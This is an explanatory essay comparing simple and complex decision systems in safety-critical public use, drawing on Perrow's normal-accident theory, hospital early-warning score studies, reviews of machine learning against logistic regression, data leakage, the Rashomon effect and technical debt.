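# When added complexity makes deployed AI less safe, and when a simpler system should be preferred

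## What makes a deployed AI system complex, and what has that to do with safety?

Hospitals, road authorities, benefit offices and water companies use software to help them make decisions about people. Some programs apply a rule that an official wrote, or add up points that a nurse could add on paper. Others use machine learning, in which a computer fits a pattern to past cases and applies it to new ones. An organisation can often choose either kind for the same job. The choice matters most in safety-critical public deployment, meaning use on members of the public where an error can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty or income. A more elaborate system may identify more of the patients who are about to collapse, but it may also fail in ways that a paper chart cannot. The standard for judging it is the simple baseline, meaning the least elaborate method that does the job acceptably,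 which may be a points score or what staff do now.

### From written rules to AI agents

Hospitals have used several of the available methods to identify patients on ordinary wards who will soon need intensive care or die, so this task is a convenient running example across the range of methods.

Rule systems, which are software that makes decisions by following rules people wrote, are the least flexible method. For example, a hospital ward might have a rule to call a doctor whenever a patient's pulse passes a fixed limit.

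A points score combines several such rules. *The National Early Warning Score* (NEWS), from the Royal College of Physicians, uses six routine measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature. Staff give points for each abnormal value and add them up. In the college's *Chart 2* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 is the threshold for an urgent response, and at 7 or more the response team must include staff with critical care skills.

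Logistic regression also adds up weighted inputs, but a computer estimates the weights from past patients. The model computes s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the inputs and b₀, b₁, b₂, … are the estimated weights, and then converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Anyone can check this calculation in a spreadsheet.

A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110 or the patient is over 70. Boosted decision trees are a large collection of small trees, built one after another so that each corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. Trees can combine inputs, so that a fast pulse counts for more when blood pressure is falling. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) built a boosted-tree model with 97 inputs. An earlier version of their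 score used logistic regression.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, connected by a few hundred to many billions of adjustable weights. It can work on raw images, sound or text, where nobody could list the useful inputs by hand. A large language model is a very large neural network, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes answers to written requests. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. An AI agent uses a language model and software tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, filling in a form and sending it.

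This order is based on how intricate a pattern each method can fit. It is only rough, because a tax office's rule system may have thousands of rules that no one person understands.

### The model and the system around it

The tax office example shows that "complex" is ambiguous. Model complexity is how many adjustable parameters a single model has and how intricate a pattern it can fit. Pipeline complexity is how many parts the deployed system has, including data feeds, models, software, vendors and people, and how much those parts depend on one another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also counts procurement practices, review procedures and staff incentives as parts of an AI system.

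The model and the system around it often become more complex together. To run eCARTv5 live, Churpek and colleagues needed a message feed from each hospital's electronic records, a scoring engine on Amazon's cloud computers and a link that wrote the score back into the record. Gaps in the 97 inputs also differed between hospital groups. One had more missing blood counts, and another had more missing trends in breathing rate. A nurse with a NEWS chart needs none of this, but a hospital whose record system computes NEWS automatically needs many of the same feeds, even though the model is simple enough to fit on a card.

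A change to a system can also make its pipeline simpler and its model more complex. Suppose a benefits office handles claimants' letters with four programs, which turn the scan into text, sort letters by keyword, pick out dates and amounts, and flag urgent cases. If a single large language model replaces all four, the pipeline shrinks to one program, but the model at its centre grows from a few hundred written rules to billions of parameters. The office has fewer connections between programs that can fail, and needs fewer staff to keep them working together. But when the system records a wrong date, a clerk can no longer check a separate program that reads dates. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that a large model only seems to remove interactions between parts, because it combines a great many parts, inputs and human judgements into one.

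The saving may not last, since offices tend to surround a large model with filters, logs and reviewers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns operators of dams, treatment works and similar facilities that adding AI usually makes the overall system more complex.

### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

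The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea that complexity itself causes accidents by studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he recounts that a relief valve failed and an emergency system pumped in water to keep the reactor cool. Pressure was rising in one vessel, and the operators throttled the pumps back for fear of overfilling it. They could not see that pressure was falling in the core, and the loss of cooling damaged the core. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had done the same in September 1977, but an engineer's memo about it stalled inside the company that built both reactors. The memo was one of very many, nobody at the company had behaved strangely, and the memo's importance became clear only after the accident.

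Perrow called this a normal accident. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the character of the system, which no amount of training or good equipment removes, not that they are frequent. Two properties produce them. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little slack in which to catch a mistake. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), Perrow added that warnings and safeguards are extra parts too, so adding them can create new kinds of accident. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he was still asking whether some industrial systems have so much catastrophic potential that they should not exist.

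Charles Perrow did not attribute every disaster to complexity. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion on serious management failures. His theory of normal accidents therefore rests on fewer cases than the usual lists of catastrophes suggest.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and electricity grid management, where people do hazardous, intricate work every day and catastrophes are rare. They credited the way people run these organisations: leaders treat safety as a goal alongside performance, crews learn from near misses, and both people and equipment have backups. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence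 and Robust Human Organizations*, applied the idea to AI, arguing that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both schools. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled. Controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. So the high-reliability cases are not the kind of system Perrow worried about, and their good record does not refute him. They also object that Perrow considered only one way of making a system safer, adding backups. They grant that backups can do harm. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off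 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, cut out needless complexity or loosen the links between parts, and these measures often cost less.

This criticism seems right, and it makes Perrow's theory more useful to someone choosing a system. Perrow asked whether an accident was inevitable, but a buyer can ask how many hidden interactions a design has and how much time staff will have to catch one. A ward score that prompts a nurse to check on a patient is loosely coupled, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary check. Software that stops a family's payments before anyone has read the file is tightly coupled, even if its rule is simple. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies Perrow's theory to AI and concludes that more complex AI parts with broader roles make a system harder to understand and so cause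 more normal accidents. This conclusion is deduced from the theory and needs evidence from deployed systems.

### Capability, safety and three measures of accuracy

A system's capability is what it can do on a test, while its safety depends on how much harm it does in use, so a good test result doesn't show that a system is safe. Kroll and colleagues cite an American health-care model whose flaw Obermeyer and colleagues exposed in 2019. The model helped to decide which patients should get extra care, and its developers had used the cost of past care as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, and it could have done so even if it had predicted cost perfectly.

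Accuracy still matters, and three measures of it recur in the evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate within a day, and a score raises an alarm for 100 of the 1,000.

| | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No alarm | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the score catches, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Lowering the alarm threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers PPV, because it also sets off more alarms for patients who are fine.

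The third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, and it does not depend on where the threshold lies. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients who deteriorate have scores of 8 and 4, and three who do not deteriorate have scores of 6, 3 and 1. Of the six pairs of a case and a non-case, five are in the right order and only the 4 and the 6 are reversed, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

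A score with an AUROC of that size can still raise many false alarms, because patients who stay well far outnumber those who deteriorate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays, and NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829. With the alarm set at 5 points, its sensitivity was 51.5% and its PPV was 9.5%, so more than nine in ten alarms were not followed within a day by death or a move to intensive care. Those figures count each reading separately. Counted by hospital stay, NEWS reached 5 at some point for 84.2% of the patients who deteriorated, and in 31.8% of all stays. A comparison of two systems therefore has to use figures that count the same thing.

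### Two chains from complexity to harm

Complexity can affect how many people come to harm in two opposing ways. One is through accuracy. A more flexible model fits patterns that a points score misses, so it ranks patients better. Staff then get more correct alarms for the same effort and act sooner, and fewer people come to harm. Each step can fail. Edelson and colleagues point out that staff are likely to ignore a score with many false alarms, and that a score that misses cases may give them a false sense of security. They also cite studies across several hospitals in which mortality among high-risk patients fell after an alert system was introduced. In one of these, staff moved patients to intensive care earlier and rechecked vital signs more often. Such studies are open to bias because other things in a hospital change over the same period. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled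 Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a systematic review that found only one trial that randomized individual patients, and it showed no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

More flexible models and longer pipelines bring failures that are hard to foresee, notice or repair. Designers cannot anticipate every interaction. Staff may use wrong scores for months because they look just like correct ones, and when staff find the fault, there may be no single part to fix. One contributor is hidden technical debt, the future maintenance cost and risk that design choices create and accuracy tests do not reveal. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies on it. Another contributor is a larger attack surface, which means more points where an attacker can influence the system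 or extract something from it. Systems without a learned model can fail in these ways too. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a badly formatted update to one security product, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

Both chains can operate in the same system at once, but their effects appear in different records. A gain in accuracy shows up in tests before purchase, as a figure the vendor can publish. The problems caused by extra complexity appear later, as repair bills, workarounds and incidents that staff may never connect with the purchase. Buyers who compare only test scores will therefore tend to favour the complex system, while those who look only at incident reports will tend to favour the simple one, because its errors can go unreported. When a paper chart gives a deteriorating patient too few points, for example, nothing has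 broken down, and the notes record only that the patient got worse.

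## How much accuracy does a more complex model buy?

The accuracy gained from a more complex model depends on the kind and amount of data. On tables of records, such as ages, blood tests and payment histories, a more flexible model often gains little over a carefully built simple one, though it sometimes gains a lot. On images, speech and free text, it nearly always gains a lot.

### Six warning scores on the same patients

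Edelson and colleagues compared six hospital scores, and the results were a clear win for machine learning and a defeat for two commercial products. The data came from adult stays on ordinary wards at seven sites of the Yale New Haven hospital system, in the north-eastern United States, from March 2019 to November 2023. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on the ward or moved straight from it to intensive care. A nurse can work out three of the scores by hand, namely NEWS, its revision NEWS2, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three, eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, are commercial. Epic also makes the patient-record software that covered 48% of American acute hospital beds in 2022.

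The researchers aligned the six scores in time and drew one moment at random from each stay so that long stays did not count for more, repeating the draw 100 times. For a moderate-risk alarm, they set each score's threshold to catch about the same share of true cases as NEWS does at 5 points. For a high-risk alarm, they set it to match the specificity (the share of non-cases that set off no alarm) of NEWS at 7 points.

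| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate alarm | PPV, high alarm | Median warning, high alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

Warning time is the time from a patient's first alarm to the deterioration, and it counts as zero hours for patients the score missed. The Rothman Index's median warning time is zero because its high alarm caught fewer than half of the patients who deteriorated.

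eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC at every one of the seven sites. The gain is easier to grasp in alarms. At the moderate threshold it flagged 73,761 stays and NEWS flagged 115,301, yet the two caught almost the same number of deteriorating patients, 13,989 and 14,055. NEWS did give earlier warning there, a median of 31 hours against 22. At the high threshold eCARTv5 caught 1,473 more patients than NEWS while flagging 4,809 fewer stays.

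NEWS beat Epic's index on AUROC, on PPV at both thresholds and on warning time at the high one. At the moderate threshold a nurse would meet about sixteen alarms for each correct one with Epic's index, half as many again as with NEWS. NEWS and the Rothman Index tie on AUROC, and the advantage of NEWS lies in its PPV. (In their abstract the researchers give NEWS an AUROC of 0.831, which is the figure for NEWS2.)

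Edelson and colleagues disclose that Dana Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and that she and Matthew Churpek receive royalties from patents on the score. AgileMD names her as its co-founder and chief medical officer. The study also treated the scores unequally. The hospitals' own software produced the Rothman and Epic scores at the time, where staff could see them, while the researchers computed the other four afterwards from the records. If a visible alarm prompts staff to treat a patient in time, the patient never deteriorates and the alarm counts as false. However, the pattern was much the same at the sites that sent alarms to nurses' phones and at the sites that did not.

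Scores also tend to look slightly more accurate when they are computed afterwards. Churpek and colleagues compared live and recomputed eCARTv5 scores in one group of patients and found AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.825, respectively. That difference is small compared with the lead of 0.066 over NEWS, and the conflict of interest seems unlikely to explain the whole lead either. Still, the same inventors took part in both of these large tests. Epic's index did better against NEWS in earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt researchers counted calls to the emergency team as deterioration, and staff may have made some of those calls because they had seen Epic's score.

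NEWS's win over two AI products may not be evidence for simpler models, because those products may be hardly more flexible than a regression. Yale New Haven Health's (2024) announcement calls eCART the only one of the six tools that uses advanced machine learning. The result is better evidence about vendors than about complexity. Epic had published no peer-reviewed study of how it built and tested its index, and on these figures a hospital that bought it for the AI label would have done better with NEWS, a free chart. Simple scores did not always do well either, since MEWS had the lowest AUROC of the six tools.

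### What the winning score's lead consists of

Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5, a boosted-tree model, on 901,491 admissions to Illinois hospitals and tested it on 1,769,461 admissions in other states. It reached an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.775 for its predecessor, the logistic regression eCARTv2, and 0.766 for NEWS, a paper chart. (These figures count every reading of every patient, which tends to lower the AUROC compared with one reading per stay.) The boosted trees therefore scored about 0.06 higher than the regression. The regression, built on about 270,000 admissions, beat NEWS by less than 0.01, and by 0.001 in a later test on 205,946 new admissions. In one table in the paper, the regression is ahead of eCARTv5 in one health system, 0.812 to 0.807, although according to the text eCARTv5 was ahead at every hospital. The regression's figures for two neighbouring systems may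 have been swapped in print, because the later test shows the reverse order.

The researchers offer three possible reasons for the gain: boosted trees, the addition of trends over time, and newer data. Only the first concerns model complexity. Two of the inputs eCARTv5 relies on most are the fastest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores uses. Both numbers are already on a nurse's chart, so a points score could include them. The team did not fit a regression to the same 97 inputs in this study, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the inputs and how much from the method. They cite earlier work, including their own, in which boosted trees beat regression on this task, so the method probably accounts for part of the gain.

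*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (Afrifa-Yamoah, Peprah-Yamoah and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the model from the effect of the data. The study followed 13,519 men without high blood pressure for ten years. Given the same 25 inputs, a logistic regression and three tree-based methods all reached an AUROC of about 0.77, and a version with six inputs did almost as well. Linking the men's survey answers to national records of prescriptions and medical services raised the AUROC by 0.05. Adding a source of records makes the pipeline more complex but leaves the model as simple as before. A health service that wants more accuracy may therefore be able to get it by adding a data feed, which it would have to maintain, while keeping a formula that fits in a spreadsheet.

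### Machine learning against logistic regression

Reviews of many comparisons give a better idea than one hospital task of how often added complexity improves accuracy. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 medical studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that had built both a logistic regression and a machine-learning model for the same yes-or-no outcome. The machine-learning models included decision trees, random forests (which average many separately grown trees) and neural networks. The reviewers could extract 282 head-to-head comparisons from 58 of the studies.

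The reviewers counted a comparison as low in bias only if it met five criteria. The researchers had to test both models soundly on data kept apart from the fitting, give both the same inputs, and treat continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, the same way in both. If they selected inputs in advance or corrected for rare outcomes, they had to do so for both models. The reviewers then measured the gap on the logit scale, ln(A/(1 − A)) for an AUROC of A, because AUROC cannot go above 1 and gains of the same size are harder to achieve near that limit.

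In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC between machine learning and regression was 0.00 on the logit scale. In the other 137, machine learning led by 0.34, which would raise a regression's AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.85. The apparent advantage therefore came from comparisons set up in ways that favored machine learning, often unintentionally. The margin of error around the zero average is 0.18 either way, which gives a range of 0.77 to 0.83 in the same example, so a modest average gain from machine learning remains possible.

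The review excluded models that read images or signals and those with very large numbers of inputs. The typical study had only 1,250 patients and eight cases of the outcome for every candidate input, which is too little data to show how accurate a flexible model can be. Also, 56 of the 71 studies did not report calibration, which is whether, for example, a fifth of the patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. A hospital needs to know this if it uses the probability itself and not only the ranking of patients.

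In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw on newer comparisons and simulations to argue that no method is best everywhere. Medical tables tend to suit regression because they have few patients, noisy measurements and a handful of inputs with nearly linear effects, while large datasets with many interacting inputs suit machine learning. They cite a study in which a random forest needed more than twenty times as many cases per input as a regression before its results became stable. They advise funders to spend on better data before more elaborate models. The paper is a viewpoint and adds no new pooled estimate, but its account of when each method works best fits the evidence better than a blanket verdict for either.

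A flexible model trained on too little data fits chance patterns in that data, which statisticians call overfitting. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a pooled analysis of 28 studies on patients who had had a heart attack, shows the effect. Random forests ranked patients best on the data used to build them, scoring 0.87 on a measure close to AUROC, but they scored 0.10 lower on validation data, while logistic regression stayed at 0.80.

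### When answers leak into the test

Data leakage can bias a comparison in a way that readers of a published study usually can't see. It happens when a model's inputs carry information about the answer that the model would not have in real use, so it scores well on the test and worse afterwards. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure and had the patient's blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. The paper sorts the causes into eight types, including testing a model on the cases it learned from, filling gaps in the data before setting the test cases aside, putting the same patient in both the training and test data, and training a model on later years to predict earlier ones.

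Political scientists believed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression at predicting civil wars. A review of twelve papers on the subject found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were superior. Three of them mishandled missing values. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled. The fourth team included inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Once these errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old kinds of regression.

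Leakage had also inflated the regressions' scores, but less, probably because a flexible model is better at finding any pattern, including one that exists only by mistake. If so, leakage will tend to favour the more complex model, and buyers should look hardest at tests that the complex model wins by a surprising margin.

Data leakage is common. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields in the 2023 journal version of their study, and by May 2024 Princeton University's running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These are lower bounds compiled from other people's reviews, so they don't show what share of all studies is wrong. The civil-war errors weren't visible in the text of the papers, and finding them took the code and data, which vendors rarely share. A public body can work around this by testing the product on its own recent cases, which the vendor has never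 seen, and by checking whether staff would have each input at the time of prediction. Afrifa-Yamoah and colleagues applied this second check to their own work. Adding the men's blood-pressure history from later surveys raised their AUROC, but some of that history came from the same years as the diagnoses, so they did not count the gain as an improvement in prediction.

### A contest to predict children's lives

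Keeping the test cases secret removes much of the risk of leakage. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which did this. The data came from a long-running study of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents, and included 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. From these data, 160 teams predicted six outcomes for each family when the child was fifteen, such as school grades, eviction, material hardship and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers gave the teams the age-fifteen answers for half of the families and held back the rest.

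The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 1 − (squared error of the predictions) ÷ (squared error of guessing the average for everyone). A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers compared them with a regression that used only the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome or a closely related measure at age nine. The best machine-learning entries were only slightly better than this regression.

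The entries also made similar errors. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the team's method, which suggests that the records did not contain what decided those families' futures. Many agencies that want to score families have data much like this, and the contest is the best available guide to how much a complex model would gain from it. The gain might be larger with a country's full tax or benefit records, since the contest had only about 2,100 training families for almost 13,000 variables.

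### Why so many models tie

In each of these cases many different models fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the loss of model f, a measure of its error on the data, and let f* be the model in F with the smallest loss. For a small margin ε,

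R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The Rashomon set holds every model whose loss is within a margin ε of the best. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for decision trees, in which the loss is the number of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each end point of the tree, and the margin is a percentage of the best loss. For example, if the best tree makes 95 mistakes and has five end points, with a penalty of 1 each, its loss is 100. With a 3% margin, the set includes every tree with a loss of 103 or less, and these trees may use quite different inputs.

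Noisy outcomes enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. An outcome is noisy if two people with identical records can end up differently. For example, one of two patients with the same age, pulse and blood tests may go to intensive care while the other recovers, but any model that sees only those records must give them the same risk. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains how noise leads towards simple models. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so a flexible model that has fitted the noise does badly on new cases. When the analyst sees this, they restrict the search to less flexible models. A larger share of the models in that smaller class look about equally good.

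Sampling error makes small differences in accuracy harder to detect when error rates are high. On 1,000 test cases, the measured error rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 0.4 points for one that is wrong 2% of the time. A half-point difference in true error rate would be hard to detect between two credit-scoring models, though testing both on the same cases helps somewhat. The same difference would be easier to detect between two programs that read printed digits, because they make fewer errors.

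Two models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about a particular claimant, so an agency that picks one of them decides that person's case partly by chance. Hu and colleagues note that an individual's predicted risk can also change a good deal when the same team repeats the same method on a new sample of the same size, especially if the sample is small. This happens with simple models too. Hu and colleagues cite a review in which 73% of medical regression models used fewer cases than the recommended minimum.

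### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses the Rashomon effect to make the best-known argument that public decisions rarely need a black box, meaning a model too complicated for a person to follow. Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin replies that this conflict does not arise when the Rashomon set is large, because if very many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them are probably simple.

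In the mathematical version of the argument, models are points in a space, with similar models close together. A large Rashomon set contains whole neighbourhoods of good models. Simple classes of model can often approximate complex ones, as a gentle curve can run close to a wigglier one, so each neighbourhood is likely to contain a simple model. The argument requires enough noise to make the set large and a simple class that can closely approximate the complex one. Rudin concludes that when both conditions hold, an agency that uses a black box for a high-stakes decision loses the ability to check the model's reasoning and gains no accuracy.

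She counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a logistic regression, a short decision tree, a points score with computer-chosen points, or a generalised additive model. An additive model replaces each weighted input in a regression with a curve: s = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … A regression can only make the risk of reoffending rise or fall with age in a straight line, while an additive model can let it fall and then level off. A person can plot each curve and see whether it makes sense. She also thinks Breiman underrated decision trees. The 1984 method he used chose one split at a time without revisiting earlier ones, whereas current programs can search for the best short tree in seconds or minutes.

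Rudin's evidence from credit scoring begins with Bruce Hoadley's comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. Hoadley designed scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, and reported that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on the test sample. He tried adding interactions between inputs, but nothing improved on his large scorecard. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's case was an exception. Rudin considers it typical and cites two later studies on newer FICO data in which simple models were again as accurate as complex ones.

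This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Hoadley's account is an insider's recollection in a published discussion, without data that others can check. Rudin co-authored both newer studies, and her 2025 paper does not give their figures. The independent medical reviews support her more strongly than the evidence from the credit industry does.

Her own experience suggests that a readable model can help people improve its accuracy, a benefit that accuracy tables miss. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Boosted trees and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could read the regression, they could point out what looked wrong. The team then corrected the data and redefined the problem, and the readable model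 ended up more accurate as a result.

Older methods for listing a whole Rashomon set needed enormous amounts of memory, since even twenty yes-or-no inputs allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. Heile and colleagues' program recovers nearly the whole set for decision trees far faster than earlier programs. An agency could then search the near-best trees for one that treats groups more evenly, leaves out an input its lawyers object to, or simplifies the pipeline by depending on the fewest live data feeds.

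### Where the argument gives way

Rudin limits her claim to noisy outcomes and accepts that very large neural networks dominate image and language recognition. She attributes this to the low noise in these tasks. The correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so models can keep improving towards perfect accuracy and the Rashomon set does not grow. Hu and colleagues likewise accept that machine learning is clearly superior on medical images and text.

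Noise is probably not the whole explanation. Whether a patient will die within a year is a noisy outcome even if the only input is a chest scan, yet a points score cannot be built directly on a million pixels. The second of Rudin's conditions fails here, because no simple model is nearly as accurate as a network that has learned to find the outline of a lung. The same is true of recorded speech, such as an emergency call that software has to transcribe. The distinction for public bodies is therefore fairly clear. Software that reads scans, transcribes calls or sorts letters needs a complex model to work at all, and the alternative is to have people do the task, whereas software that scores people from database columns usually has a simple alternative worth testing.

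A complex model may gain more accuracy on very large tables. eCARTv5 works on a table and predicts a noisy outcome, since a move to intensive care depends partly on a doctor's judgement and on whether a bed is free. It still beat NEWS and an older regression by a wide margin. This may be because its training data held about 330 transfers to intensive care for each of its 97 inputs. The Australian blood-pressure study, in which all methods tied, had 52 cases per input, and the typical study in the 2019 review had eight. By a common rule of thumb, a regression needs ten cases per input. If a flexible model needs twenty times as many, or 200, only eCARTv5 had enough. Three data points are too few to establish a rule, and the tasks differ in other ways. But the pattern suggests that a national agency with millions of records should expect more from a complex model than a single hospital should.

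Rudin could fairly reply that none of these studies tested a well-optimised simple model. NEWS is a chart for nurses, not an optimised model, and eCARTv2 did not include the trends. A generalised additive model with curves for all 97 inputs might close most of the gap. The eCARTv5 results refute the idea that any simple score is accurate enough, but her narrower claim about well-optimised simple models remains untested on this task.

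Another difficulty is that the analyst has to choose the margin ε within which two models count as equal. A one-percentage-point difference in error rate that looks like a tie in a research paper means 3,000 more wrong decisions a year for an agency that handles 300,000 benefit claims. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm each error does and how easily the agency can correct it, so ε can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone.

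A newer kind of model challenges the advice that small tables favour simple methods. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a different random process. Because the network has already learned what relationships in tables tend to look like, it needs no further training on a new table. It takes the labelled rows and the row to predict, and returns an answer in one pass. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better on average than boosted trees, and in under three seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. A successor released in November 2025, TabPFN-2.5, raised the limit to 50,000 rows.

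These results weaken the claim that simple and complex models tie because data are scarce, since such a network has already learned from other data. They don't weaken the explanation based on noise, because no amount of earlier training can distinguish two patients whose records are the same. An average over many benchmark tables is also weak evidence about one agency's table, where there may be no gain. The network is also much more complex than a scorecard. A caseworker can't read its reasoning, and an agency that uses it in this form has to supply its labelled past cases for every prediction. For most agencies, TabPFN is probably most useful for testing whether a complex model would improve accuracy. An analyst can spend an afternoon running it on the agency's own past cases, and if it doesn't beat the scorecard by a margin that matters, there is little reason to buy anything elaborate.

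## How does complexity turn into maintenance failures?

An accuracy test measures how a system performs on the day of the test. After that, someone has to keep the system working as other departments change their records, suppliers update their software and the people who built it leave. Software engineers call the extra work that a shortcut creates for later technical debt, a term that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A shortcut can be worth taking if the team later does that work, for example by writing the missing tests or deleting unused code.

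*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine learning adds its own technical debt. It observes that teams can launch a learned system quickly and cheaply but then find it difficult and expensive to maintain. The system's behaviour depends on data as well as code, so a change in the data can break it even if the code stays the same. The debt is hidden because much of it lies in the connections between parts, which the usual tools for checking code do not examine.

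### One redefined field

An invented benefits office shows how this happens. The office wants to find claims that it is overpaying, and its staff can check 500 claims a month. A logistic regression ranks the claims using two inputs:

s = −3 + 0.5g + 0.4c

g is the gap, in hundreds of pounds a month, between the pay in the tax department's records and the pay the claimant declared, and c is the number of times the claimant changed jobs in the past year. The office converts s into a probability of overpayment and checks the 500 claims with the highest probabilities. In a normal month, the lowest probability among those claims is about 15%, and staff find an overpayment in 125 of them.

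Two claimants, Anna and Brian, declare their take-home pay, which is also what the tax department's field holds. Anna has declared hers correctly and has changed jobs twice. Brian has left £300 a month off his claim and has not changed jobs. In April the tax department, for good reasons of its own, redefines the field as pay before deductions. Anna's deductions are £400 a month, so the gap between her declared pay and the tax record, in hundreds of pounds, rises from 0 to 4. Brian earns too little to have any deductions, so his gap stays at 3.

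| | g | c | s | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, March | 0 | 2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Brian, March | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Anna, April | 4 | 2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Brian, April | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |

In March, staff would have checked Brian but not Anna. In April they check Anna, and Brian drops out of the top 500 because thousands of honest taxpayers like her now rank above him. Sculley and colleagues call this weakness an unstable data dependency, meaning an input from a system that someone else owns and may change at any time. Even correcting a faulty input can do damage, because a model trained on it has adjusted to the fault.

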